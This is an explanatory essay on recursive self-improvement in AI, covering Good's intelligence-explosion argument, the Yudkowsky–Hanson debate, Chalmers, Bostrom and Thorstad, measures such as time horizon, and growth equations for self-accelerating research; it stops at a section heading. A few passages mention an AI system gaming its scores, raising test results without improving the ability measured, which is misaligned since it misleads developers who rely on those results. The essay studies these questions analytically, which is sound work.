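# Can an AI system sustain and accelerate its own improvement?

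## What self-accelerating improvement is and what it demands of a machine

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps make better AI, which then helps more. Some version of it already exists, since engineers at AI companies use one generation of models to write code for the next. It is much less clear whether the process could come to drive itself. For that, people would have to build an AI system that finds a way of improving whose gains make further gains easier, most likely in AI development itself, and that keeps the process growing exponentially or faster. Growth is exponential when the percentage increase is the same in every equal stretch of time, and faster than exponential when that percentage rises.

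### Good's argument and its gap

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

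Good (1959) had sketched the same idea in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, which imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to work on the design of a better one. He expected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so the transition from having no very good machines to having a great many would be very short. By 1965 he also guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He thought all this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument is about what happens after the first such machine arrives.

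Good left one step of his argument unstated. If people design the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design a machine better than itself. If the new machine is also a better designer, the step repeats. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes this repetition as a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on.

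A machine's ability to build a better successor does not determine how much better the successor is or how long it takes to build. Suppose a machine's skill at designing AI starts at 100 on some scale, and its first successor scores 110. Here are three ways the chain of successors could continue.

| Generations built | Steady gains (10 points each time) | Compounding gains (10% each time) | Shrinking gains (each half the last) |
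|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 115 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | just under 120 |
| 50 | 600 | 11,739 | just under 120 |

Every machine in every column builds a better one, so Good's premise holds in all of them, but only the compounding column resembles an explosion. With steady gains, the improvement per generation falls from 10% to below 2%, and with shrinking gains, the chain never passes 120, however long it runs.

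The table also shows generations, not years. The generation time is how long it takes to get from one AI to the better AI it helps make. Fifty generations take half a century if each lasts a year, but only a little over four years if each lasts a month. We can't tell from Good's premises which of these cases would hold, and "unquestionably" is too strong a word for what he had shown. He may still have been right, but the case for an explosion has to rest on facts about the size and timing of the gains.

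### How the loop runs today

At present, the improvement loop runs through companies rather than through a single machine that designs its successor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this loop. In its baseline version, human labour and AI capability together produce algorithmic improvements, which accumulate as algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency and training compute together determine how capable the next AI model is, and that model then contributes to the next round of improvements.

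Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a training run needs to reach a given capability, so it doubles when the computing power needed halves. One simple way to track it is to estimate how long it would now take to train a model that matches an old one. A model matches GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, if it has the same average error at predicting text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to do this by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

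In one turn of the loop, a researcher might suspect that a different mix of training data would help. A model writes the code for a small trial, runs it and summarises the result, and the researcher decides whether to believe it. Most trials yield no improvement, but one might show that a change cuts the computing power needed for a given performance by, say, 5 per cent, and the company keeps that change. Some months later, the company combines all the changes it has kept in a full-size training run, and researchers use the resulting stronger model for the next batch of trials.

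AI development uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model, experimental compute goes into experiments, and inference compute runs finished models, including the copies that do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments took the other 90 per cent. This matters for the loop because a cleverer model can propose more experiments without supplying any more chips to run them on. If experiments limit progress, they are a bottleneck, meaning an input that holds back the whole process however much the other inputs improve.

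In the simplest form of the model, algorithmic efficiency and training compute multiply, so doubling efficiency on the same chips produces as capable an AI system as doubling the chips with the old methods. This is only an approximation, because some algorithmic advances have paid off mainly in very large training runs. If the stock of chips stopped growing, better algorithms might deliver less than the multiplication implies.

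Efficiency gains also affect later gains directly, without first producing a better model. A discovery can lead to others, or it can use up an easy idea and leave harder ones. Money creates a wider loop, because more capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data.

### Three yardsticks

To judge how strong this loop is, researchers need to measure capability and its effect on research. Three measures recur throughout the subject.

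The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The index is useful for comparing models and for asking how much more research a company gets done when its models gain a point, though a point has no everyday meaning.

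METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, developed the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon does not directly measure how fast the AI works, and the model may finish such a task in minutes or need all night.

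Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance raises the output of a person or a team. A large uplift on one kind of work can mean a small uplift in research as a whole. Suppose a researcher spends five days of a ten-day project writing code and the other five waiting for experiments to finish. An assistant that makes the coding four times as fast cuts the project to six and a quarter days. The researcher reports an uplift of 4, but the project is only 1.6 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues point out that labour is only part of what research uses, so a gain on people's own tasks tends to overstate the gain in research output. They also consider both the ECI and the time horizon flawed measures of capability, but use the ECI because they have nothing better.

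### One name for several processes

The origin of the term "recursive self-improvement" is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, with popularizing and perhaps coining it, as an extension of Good's argument. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) has a section on what he called seed AI. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a collection of how different authors have used such terms, quotes his later definition of seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The collection also includes the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and called the event "the Singularity", a point past which existing models of the world would no longer work. Later writers have often conflated Vinge's term, which refers to an outcome,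 with Yudkowsky's, which refers to a mechanism.

Yudkowsky's seed AI suggests a program that reads its own code, changes it and runs the new version. This could be quick, since it needs no factory or large training run between versions. It is limited for today's language models because most of what they can do lies in their weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and nobody knows how to edit those by hand the way a programmer edits code. A model can more easily rewrite the software around it, meaning the instructions, tools and routines that direct its work.

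An AI that trains its successor designs and trains a new system but stays unchanged itself. The gains can reach the weights, where most of the ability is, but every round requires a training run, which takes chips and time.

In practice, AI companies work in a messier way than either. People and models improve the next model together, with people choosing the goals, checking the results and buying the hardware. In *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says developers have worked this way for years.

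There is no settled definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Fortune reported that some leading companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others count only fully autonomous work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even where people still do almost all of the work, or where the gains soon fizzle out. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. So when one company announces that RSI has begun and another says that it is still some way off, they may well agree about the facts. The broad sense is more convenient, as long as the writer says each time whether the automation is partial or full.

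### Feedback, automation, acceleration, explosion

Cunningham and colleagues try to get out of this muddle by dropping the disputed term where they can and defining four narrower ones.

*Feedback* exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. This condition is so weak that most technologies meet it (people use machine tools to make machine tools), and AI has met it for a long time. Evidence that models help to build models shows only that feedback exists.

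*Full automation* means that AI can do the work of human researchers. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, called automatability, AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company could reach that point and still employ researchers, because new methods spread slowly or the law requires people in the process.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that progress in AI keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing hardware and other outside inputs stop growing. One test would be to freeze a company's headcount and its stock of chips, then see whether its rate of progress, in percentage terms, rises or falls as its models get better. Nobody has run that test, and outside inputs have been growing very fast. Estimates collected in the paper put growth in the world's AI chips at about 3.3 times a year, and growth in staff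 at the leading companies at two to three times a year over 2023–2025. Progress could therefore be rapid now even if the feedback loop would slow down as soon as hiring and chip purchases levelled off. The paper's own rough calculation puts present feedback below the level that self-sustaining acceleration needs, though rising.

Neither full automation nor self-sustaining acceleration guarantees the other. A laboratory with no people in it could still slow down year after year if each new idea were harder to find than the last, as in the shrinking column of the table. The definition requires human labour to stop growing, not to disappear, so a fixed staff whose models multiply their output by more and more could in principle meet it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good's "unquestionably" as an example of assuming that full automation guarantees self-sustaining acceleration.

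Good uses *intelligence explosion* loosely, to mean a very fast and very large rise in capability driven by AI's own work on AI. Cunningham and colleagues use it strictly, to mean that capability goes to infinity in finite time, a property of some equations known as a finite-time singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects this to happen in a real machine. When an equation reaches infinity on a definite date, the sensible reading is that something the equation leaves out will take over before then.

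### What the machine would have to do

A system that kept up its own acceleration would have to meet three demands, and the evidence about them comes from quite different places.

A self-improving machine would have to measure whether it is improving. In 1959, Good observed that a machine able to detect an improvement in how it classified its experiences could reward itself, and so get better without outside help. To do this, it would need a criterion for improvement. A programmer can write a formula for how cleanly a method separates clusters of points in space, but Good admitted that such a criterion is hard to supply for more general material. The problem is much harder for a general-purpose AI, since one change can make it better at algebra and worse at judging an argument, and someone has to decide whether that counts as progress. A system that optimises for a score may also game it,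 raising the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure.

Besides measuring whether it has improved, the system must determine whether its gains are compounding. In the table above, steady and compounding gains differ by only one point after two generations, so a test with an error of a few points either way could not tell them apart. By the time the difference was clear, the system would have committed a great deal of compute to one course or another.

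It would also have to turn gains into further gains. A program can get better at chess without getting any better at improving programs. In a 1959 lecture, Good said that an organisation learns when it modifies its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it, and that it does "learning of type II" when it improves its method of making those modifications. Self-acceleration requires type II learning. In AI development, that means better coding, better design of experiments, and better guesses about which ideas are worth trying. Researchers call the last of these taste, and if models lack it, human judgement will remain a bottleneck however fast they write code.

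Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate. AI research could therefore speed up sharply, at least for a time, while the effect on hospitals or building sites stayed small. Conversely, a large gain in a broad capability might not help AI improve itself.

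Lastly, the system would have to keep improving as the easy gains run out. Some kinds of improvement have a calculable limit. If the low-level routines that do a model's arithmetic already use half of the chip's capacity, perfecting them can at most double their speed. Other kinds have already yielded gains of several hundredfold and may have far to go. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has usually required an ever-growing research effort. AI research could follow the same pattern, though the systems it produces can themselves do research.

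Because ceilings differ, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model-building it is good at, followed by a stall when the remaining parts limit progress. During a spurt, an observer could easily mistake it for the start of permanent rapid improvement. To get past the stall, the system would have to notice that its old method no longer produces gains and find another whose gains compound, while there are still few results to show that the new method works.

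## Philosophical arguments that improvement would or would not feed on itself

Good's premises don't specify how much each machine would improve on the last. Philosophers and AI theorists have tried to settle this by argument, and they disagree mainly about whether the gains would shrink from one generation to the next.

### From human level to far beyond it

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) recast Good's argument as three premises. The first is that there will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries. The second is that AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, will follow within decades of AI. The third is that AI++, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, will follow within decades of AI+. Each premise carries the proviso "absent defeaters", where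 a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. Someone who thinks that the brain works in ways no artefact could copy will reject the premise.

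The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so this premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

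The argument depends most on its third premise. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator. If each system can build another that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 steps. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

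He also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10 per cent gain might lead to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total would then approach a ceiling about 21 per cent above the starting point. The shrinking gains in the earlier table also have a ceiling, but not all shrinking gains do. If each gain were 10 per cent divided by the number of the generation (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total would rise without limit, but it would take more than 600 generations to double. A sceptic therefore needs to show only that the gains shrink quickly and that the generations don't get short enough to make up for it, even if progress never stops.

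Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still finds the thesis plausible. He argues that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, whom he takes to have been only a little better at design than the average person, but who designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make, so it is little evidence about later returns. He also objects that it conflates intelligence with skill in design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

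The second complaint is less serious, because Chalmers has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming, where an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the power to create systems with that ability, and a link from there to abilities that people care about, such as doing science. The first complaint is harder to answer. The thesis has to hold for only a limited number of generations, but one example from the 1930s or 1940s can't show that it holds for enough generations.

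### Research by brains that do not change

In a 2008 essay collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could redesign the system that does its thinking, which humans have not done. He distinguished the levels at which improvement happens: evolution built the human brain, brains devised methods such as science, and those methods produced knowledge and then bridges. The people who invented science did not rewire their own neurons. An AI that wrote a better algorithm for storing memories could install it in itself, and would then be better at the next task of that kind.

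Yudkowsky compared improvement that feeds on itself to a bond whose interest is reinvested. If the owner spends the interest, they receive the same amount every year, so total receipts follow y = mt, where m is the yearly payment and t is time. If they reinvest it, growth is proportional to what is already there, dy/dt = my, which is exponential. Human knowledge already compounds to some extent, because discoveries help people make more discoveries. In his view, human knowledge has grown this way while brains stayed the same, and the curve would change once brains improved too.

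*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) applies the same reasoning to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years (the paper uses eighteen months). That interval depends on how fast human engineers work. Minds that ran a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd to expect them to need eighteen months for the next generation of chips. They might still have to wait for factories and experiments, so the example is most convincing for research that consists mainly of thinking. More generally, a regularity can break down when the conditions that produced it change, a point economists call the Lucas critique.

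This argument has a weakness: the number of researchers grew even though human brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky himself notes that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of chips. If progress was steady only because the effort kept multiplying, an AI would have to multiply its own effort just to match that pace. He adds that computing power doubled faster than spending did, which would put an AI ahead if its research output rose as fast as its computing power.

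He describes the strength of the feedback with a number from nuclear physics, k, though he warns that he does not mean to argue by analogy. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. For AI, k would be the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. If k is below 1, the process dies out. If k is slightly above 1, the process grows steadily, as the world economy does. If k is far above 1 and each round of reinvestment is quick, the process explodes.

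The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, meaning that each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more. Its output doubled every two minutes, and it was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. By this analogy, the speed of self-improvement depends as much on how long each round takes as on the return from each round.

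In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argued that a process that feeds back into itself in this way should either stop improving or improve explosively. For example, a program that optimises itself might become 50 per cent faster once and then never improve again. He thought moderate growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered very unlikely.

The Chicago pile itself suggests that he drew the distinction too sharply. Each time Enrico Fermi's team pulled the control rod out further, the neutron level rose and then leveled off. With a steady supply from outside, a process with a k of 0.5 eventually produces twice the output it would have without feedback, and one with a k of 0.9 produces ten times as much. In AI research, people provide an outside supply. AI could therefore make their research several times more productive and still be unable to keep the process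 going without them. Partial automation could remain at this stage for a long time.

Yudkowsky's evidence that returns might be high comes largely from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Returns apparently did not diminish steeply on the way to human intelligence, even under natural selection, which has no insight. He allowed that they might still do so under deliberate design. The evolutionary record also stops at the human level, while the disagreement about AI is over what happens beyond it.

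### One machine or a large community

Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours. The economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in the debate, objected less to the speed than to the idea that one project could gain such a lead. He doubted this because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

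Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would then help them build still better ones. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this strong start, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson also compared minds to cities. He argued that New York works well because many details fit together, and that nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to suddenly produce a far better one.

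Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weakly recursive, because Engelbart's tools helped his team but did not improve the brains that designed them. This may explain why Engelbart failed, but it does not show that a tighter loop would succeed. Hanson's argument has a gap too, since thousands of copies of an AI researcher could look for thousands of small insights inside one company. Chalmers notes that Ray Solomonoff discussed such a population explosion of artificial researchers in 1985. The copies would have more trouble replacing what a large public learns by using a tool in ways its makers never thought of.

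Hanson expected the first AIs to be scans of human brains, but machine learning has progressed much faster than brain scanning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls his position less relevant for that reason, and describes how the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up the case for gradual change, revisiting some of Hanson's arguments in 2018. But Hanson's point about small insights does not depend on brain scans, and AI companies do improve their models largely through many modest gains.

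Even "gradual" change in this debate is fast by ordinary standards. Yudkowsky cites a forecast by Hanson in which the world economy's doubling time falls to between a month and a year.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the question as a ratio, which Thorstad sets out as follows:

Rate of intelligence change = optimization power / recalcitrance

The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of optimization power needed for one more unit of intelligence. The equation is true by definition, so it can't show by itself that an intelligence explosion will happen, but it is useful for asking how the two quantities change as the system improves.

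Suppose the AI does the research, so that optimization power doubles whenever its intelligence does. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also doubles each time, intelligence rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. If recalcitrance halves each time, growth is faster than exponential. In Bostrom's version of this case, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months, a finite-time singularity.

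Bostrom cited Moore's law as support for falling recalcitrance. He supposed that a system's capacity would double every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which he said roughly matched the historical record. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since the effort behind each doubling of chip capacity had risen eighteenfold by 2014. He adds that doubling the transistors on a chip does not make a system twice as intelligent. Bostrom also listed ways an early AI might improve quickly, such as reading the whole Library of Congress or running on more hardware. Thorstad grants that such gains are likely, but sees no reason to expect them to continue long enough. He seems to be right about that, because each of them makes progress easier only for a while.

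### Five objections to explosive growth

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only the claim that their intelligence would then grow explosively. He first argues that exponential or faster growth through several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, which is slower than most versions of the explosion. The best reply is the much less extraordinary claim that self-sustaining acceleration could last for a tenfold gain and then stop. But this claim no longer leads to a machine that surpasses us as far as we surpass mice.

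Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find, as fish do in a pond where the easy ones are caught first. He cites the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, which fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He says AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from who works on it. But how fast research output falls also depends on the number of researchers, and better AI provides more or better researchers in a way that new drugs do not. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. The open question is whether research effort would grow faster than the problems get harder.

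Thorstad also argues from bottlenecks, and writes at one point that a single one would be enough to halt an explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can go infinitely fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. This arithmetic doesn't support so strong a claim, since a tenfold speed-up in AI research would be enormous. Yudkowsky adds that a rational system, unlike a pile of uranium, tries to get round obstacles. An AI might choose its experiments so well that it needed fewer of them, but it would have a harder time getting round the years it takes to build a chip factory.

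A bottleneck can also be outside the research loop. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research and development would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself.

The fourth objection is that improvement will run into physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and the plants that make them cost billions of dollars. Chalmers replies that there is little reason to think human intelligence is anywhere near the limit set by physics. Yudkowsky points out that nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and that each operation in the brain gives off around a million times more heat than the theoretical minimum. Intelligence far above the human level therefore seems physically possible. Thorstad has a stronger argument when he says that new mines, factories and power stations take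 time to build, though this repeats his bottleneck objection.

Lastly, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

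Whether improvement looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess ratings, each extra 400 points over an opponent multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers warned that an argument that works on one scale of intelligence can fail on a logarithmic version of it. For self-improvement, what matters is how much research a better system gets done, and neither chess points nor transistor counts measure that. Better methods can also make up for less hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and ran on about a fifth of the computing power. People found those improvements, but an AI system doing research would look for the same kind.

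### Growth that flattens out

Many things that grow at an accelerating rate later level off, following an S-shaped curve. Thorstad's example is the human population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 extended the trend to an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, such as energy. Hanson says similarly that when tools help to improve each other, the burst of improvement usually ends quickly. He counts at most three such bursts in history that substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

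Growth in AI would almost certainly flatten out eventually, but the S-curve argument gives much weaker grounds for predicting when. In the logistic, the standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99 per cent of its original rate, and at the midpoint it runs at half. An observer at the 1 per cent mark would have great trouble telling this from growth with no ceiling, and a hundredfold rise would still lie ahead.

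Scarcity aside, population growth also slowed because people in much of the world chose to have fewer children. Chalmers likewise thinks a lack of will is most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. People may decide not to build the machines, or the machines may decide not to build their successors.

### What counts as the "self"

These arguments assume that something improves itself. The writer Eryk Salvaggio asked what that something is in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026). He attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to training that rewards answers a program can check. Code suits this training well, but it doesn't follow that models are getting better at the other things they would need to do to improve themselves. He cites a study in which AI agents handled the engineering side of research projects but persisted with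 approaches that had plainly failed.

Salvaggio also worries about closed loops. Agents in a swarm that all run on the same model share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, and argues that the loop needs varied input and some signal from outside.

The comparison is apt because the howl from a loudspeaker is itself runaway growth, in which the feedback loop amplifies one frequency until the amplifier reaches its maximum output. An AI system could similarly sustain a loop that raises only its test scores, and for a while its developers might mistake this for success.

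Still, the case for self-improvement does not require a sealed system. An AI can run experiments, whose results do not depend on its opinion, and Salvaggio agrees that supplying varied input is not impossible. His criticism is strongest against identical agents working on tasks that a program grades.

His question about the self matters more widely because whether a system improves itself depends on where one draws its boundary. If the self is a single model, then the engineers, training data and chips are all outside it, and today's models do little to improve themselves. If it is a company, then hiring staff and buying chips are part of the loop, and the company improves itself as any growing firm does. If it is the whole economy, self-improvement has been going on for centuries. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration avoids some of this ambiguity by holding staff, chips and other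 outside inputs fixed. Those inputs have to include human judgement and data, because a company that buys more expert-written training examples every year has not shown that its AI can keep accelerating alone.

### What argument can and cannot settle

Reasoning can settle whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, and no experiment could change the answer. Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Thorstad's fishing pond analogy doesn't rule out acceleration either, because improvement could accelerate even as research productivity falls.

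The remaining disagreements are about quantities that people would have to measure: how much further improvement one improvement leads to on a fixed stock of chips, how quickly that return falls as the easy ideas run out, how much of research can't be hurried, and how much fresh human judgement the process uses up. Yudkowsky came to a similar view in 2013. He listed cases from chess programs to scientific papers, found that they followed different growth laws, and proposed that each side write down its assumed returns precisely enough that historical evidence could prove some of them wrong.

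The arguments about brains, cities and ponds are compatible with a k of 0.9, in which case AI would still depend on people, or 1.1, in which case it would not.

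## Growth equations: when improvement speeds up, levels off or runs away

Growth equations turn the disagreement about shrinking gains into a disagreement about numbers. Most of them start from a simple relation between how good an AI system already is and how fast it improves:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

A is a measure of the system, such as its efficiency, and k scales its rate of improvement. The growth exponent r determines how that rate changes as A rises. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so percentage growth stays constant. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, and percentage growth slows. If r is above 1, percentage growth speeds up.

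Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. The systems in this table all start at the same speed and differ only in r.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 3 years | 6.25 | 20 | no value |

With r at 1.5, each doubling of A takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so A reaches infinity after two years. The first three doublings take seven months, five months and three and a half months, and the infinitely many later doublings all fit into the remaining eight and a half months.

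*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a general formula for the latest time at which such a process reaches infinity. If A starts at 1, that time is 1 / (k × (r − 1)). With k at 1 per year, it is two years when the exponent r is 1.5, ten years when r is 1.1 and a hundred years when r is 1.01. If r is 1 or less and k stays bounded, A never reaches infinity.

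### What the infinity means

A real machine need not follow the equation all the way to infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the equation can still describe the period before it fails. With r at 1.5, A passes 100 after 1.8 years, so even if the equation broke down then, it would have correctly described a hundredfold rise.

Ord represents the breakdown by subtracting a term that starts out negligible and grows with A. For example, if the rate of improvement is A^1.5 − 0.001A^3, A at first closely follows the right-hand column of the table but levels off at 100. If the speed of improvement is limited instead, A rises in a straight line once it is improving at the maximum rate, so its percentage growth falls. Jafari and colleagues work out how a site's power, cooling and data bandwidth could set such a limit.

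On some scales, steady progress can reach infinity. Suppose an AI system makes twelve mistakes per thousand hours of work, and its engineers reduce that number by one each month. The average time between mistakes is 83 hours at the start, 1,000 hours after eleven months and infinite after twelve. Ord points out that the time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it could still be bad at learning from few examples or at thinking of anything new.

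Taking the logarithm of A can make exponential growth look linear, as with chess ratings. It can't remove a singularity, because if A goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does too.

### Deriving the exponent from a model of research

The basic equation doesn't explain why r should have one value rather than another. Most recent work on the question adapts a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

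dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here dA/dt is the rate of improvement, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers pursue the same ideas or spend time coordinating.

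The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β, so a β of 1 halves it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI companies have already made and can't repeat: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

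As long as β is above zero, a fixed research staff produces slower and slower percentage growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to population growth, which kept adding researchers.

AI changes the model because better technology can itself supply more researchers. Let C be the stock of chips and A the amount of research work that each chip supports. The quantity of AI labour is then C × A, and if AI does all the research, this replaces L:

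dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If the number of chips stays the same, δ × C^λ is a constant, and the equation again has the form k × A^r, with a growth exponent of 1 + λ − β.

When A doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, while the harder problems divide it by 2^β. So growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, which is exactly when r is above 1.

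The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of sustained research effort. In Jones's model, if effort grows at a steady percentage rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast as effort. If a company's research effort doubled every year and its efficiency doubled one and a half times a year, the returns to research would be 1.5. Researchers can therefore estimate the ratio from the two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

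However, the ratio doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the returns are 1.5 and the growth exponent is 1.2. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the returns are still 1.5, but the exponent is 1.1. With A and k both starting at 1, the singularity comes after five years in the first case and ten in the second.

### Whether more copies always help

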